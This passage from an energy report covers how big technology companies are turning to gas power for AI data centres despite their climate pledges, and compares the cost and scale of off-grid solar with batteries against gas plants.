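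The repeal may not last. Xinhua's *U.S. agency repeals major greenhouse gas emissions standards for power plants* (2026) reported that opponents were expected to sue immediately, and a new president could start writing new standards in 2029. Under the Clean Air Act, such standards apply to plants whose construction starts after the agency proposes the standards. A company building in stages until 2036 could therefore finish its first plants without carbon capture but need it on later ones.

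### What became of the climate pledges

Aschenbrenner said in 2024 that climate commitments kept the big technology companies from using gas. The four largest all now use gas or plan to, and none has formally abandoned its main climate target.

Microsoft has signed up for Chevron's West Texas plant and, according to Holbrook and colleagues, for well over 2 GW of behind-the-meter power through leases with developers such as Crusoe. According to Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026), its chief sustainability officer, Melanie Nakagawa, would not say whether the company was still on track to be carbon negative by 2030. She said Microsoft had to balance its climate goals against reliability and the need to get power quickly. The company is looking for ways to offset or reduce the gas plants' emissions.

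Microsoft's reported emissions from purchased electricity rose by 945% in 2025, but this figure is a poor measure of its shift to gas. Its electricity use grew by only 24%. Much of the increase in reported emissions came from its decision to stop relying on certificates from existing wind and solar farms and to help finance new farms instead. The certificates had lowered the emissions it reported in earlier years.

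Google resisted on-site gas the longest, according to Holbrook and colleagues, but has since planned gas turbines and fuel cells in Texas and Wyoming. It was the only major cloud company using carbon capture to cut emissions from gas directly, according to Trellis' *What the rise of natural gas-powered data centers means for emission-reduction pledges*.

Meta has come closest to giving up its target. Its emissions rose by 45% in 2025, according to *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%* (Harder, 2026). *Meta rethinks its 2030 climate goal as AI emissions soar* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the company is reconsidering its goal of net-zero emissions by 2030 but has not said what might change or when. AI has grown faster than Meta assumed when it made the pledge, according to *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (Clancy, 2026). Meta still listed the 2030 goal on its website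 in December 2026.

Amazon has more time, since its target date is 2040. It is the company behind a planned gas-powered site in Pecos County, Texas, that will be among the country's largest single sources of carbon dioxide, according to Day and Chediak. Together, that plant and Chevron's plant for Microsoft could emit up to 45 million tonnes a year. Amazon and Microsoft say their climate goals have not changed, and Amazon is considering solar panels and batteries for the Pecos County site.

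A company can burn gas and still meet some of its targets because of how it counts renewable electricity. Microsoft, for example, says it bought enough in a year to match its total use, even though much of that power was generated elsewhere or at other times. By February 2026 the four companies had contracted about 135 GW of clean capacity, nearly four times as much as three years earlier, according to S&P Global. Matching one trillion-dollar campus running at full power would take about 80 GW of wind and solar farms operating at an average of 30% of capacity.

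These purchases have financed a great deal of clean power, and the companies would probably have bought less without their pledges, but their total emissions have still risen. Fortune (2026) reports that over roughly the first five years of the pledges, emissions grew by nearly 50% at Google, 33% at Amazon, over 23% at Microsoft and over 60% at Meta. The Star's *AI data-centre boom could destroy Big Tech's net-zero plans* (2025) reports that the NewClimate Institute, a non-profit that assesses corporate pledges, called this a "climate strategy crisis".

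Aschenbrenner was probably right that the pledges delayed the use of gas, at least at Google. He overestimated how firmly they would hold once companies could not get grid power fast enough.

### Solar power and batteries

New solar farms often produce cheaper electricity than new gas plants. Without subsidies, solar power costs $40 to $98 per megawatt-hour and combined-cycle gas $51 to $129, according to a study described in Gas Outlook's *Gas plant costs rise*. But the solar figures exclude the storage needed to run a campus at night. A gas plant at a campus would also run nearly all the time, which lowers its cost per megawatt-hour. The consultancy E3 estimates about $125 for a plant that averages 25% of its capacity and much less for one that runs constantly.

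Handmer calculates that an off-grid solar campus in Texas would need 10 MW of panels on 10 acres and 24 MWh of batteries for each megawatt it supplies with 99.99% reliability. At that ratio, a 24 GW campus would need 240 GW of panels on 375 square miles, which is about five years of US solar installations at the recent pace. Handmer expects a large site to need 10–20% less.

The panels alone would cost $240 billion at about $1 per watt installed, the figure Patel used in the interview. That is $140 billion more than the off-grid gas plant, before adding batteries, and solar would save only $4 billion a year in fuel with gas at $3. Handmer thinks panels should cost far less, because the modules are only 8 cents a watt without tariffs. A company with $1 trillion could pay for the panels even at $1 per watt. Handmer's main argument is that factories can increase panel production much faster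 than turbine production.

Patel cited an estimate by the energy writer Austin Vernon that the solar campus would need 60% fewer panels if gas generators supplied 10% of its electricity, mostly in winter. The 24 GW campus would then need 96 GW of panels and, with simple-cycle turbines, would emit about 11 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. It would burn less gas and emit less than a campus powered entirely by gas, but would need nearly as many generators to cover long cloudy spells.

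Off-grid solar has not yet worked at close to this scale. Crusoe and the battery company Redwood Materials run a data centre in Nevada on 12 MW of solar panels and 63 MWh of used car batteries, with the grid as backup. It had power 99.2% of the time over seven months, according to Holbrook and colleagues. Handmer predicted in 2025 that most data centres breaking ground by 2027 would run mainly on solar power. That is very unlikely given the 75 GW of firm orders for behind-the-meter equipment, most of which burns gas.

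A campus that opens on gas could later move part of its load to solar power by adding panels and batteries as land and equipment become available. It would keep its gas generators for nights and bad weather. This suits West Texas better than the hills of southwest Pennsylvania, which have much less sun and open land.
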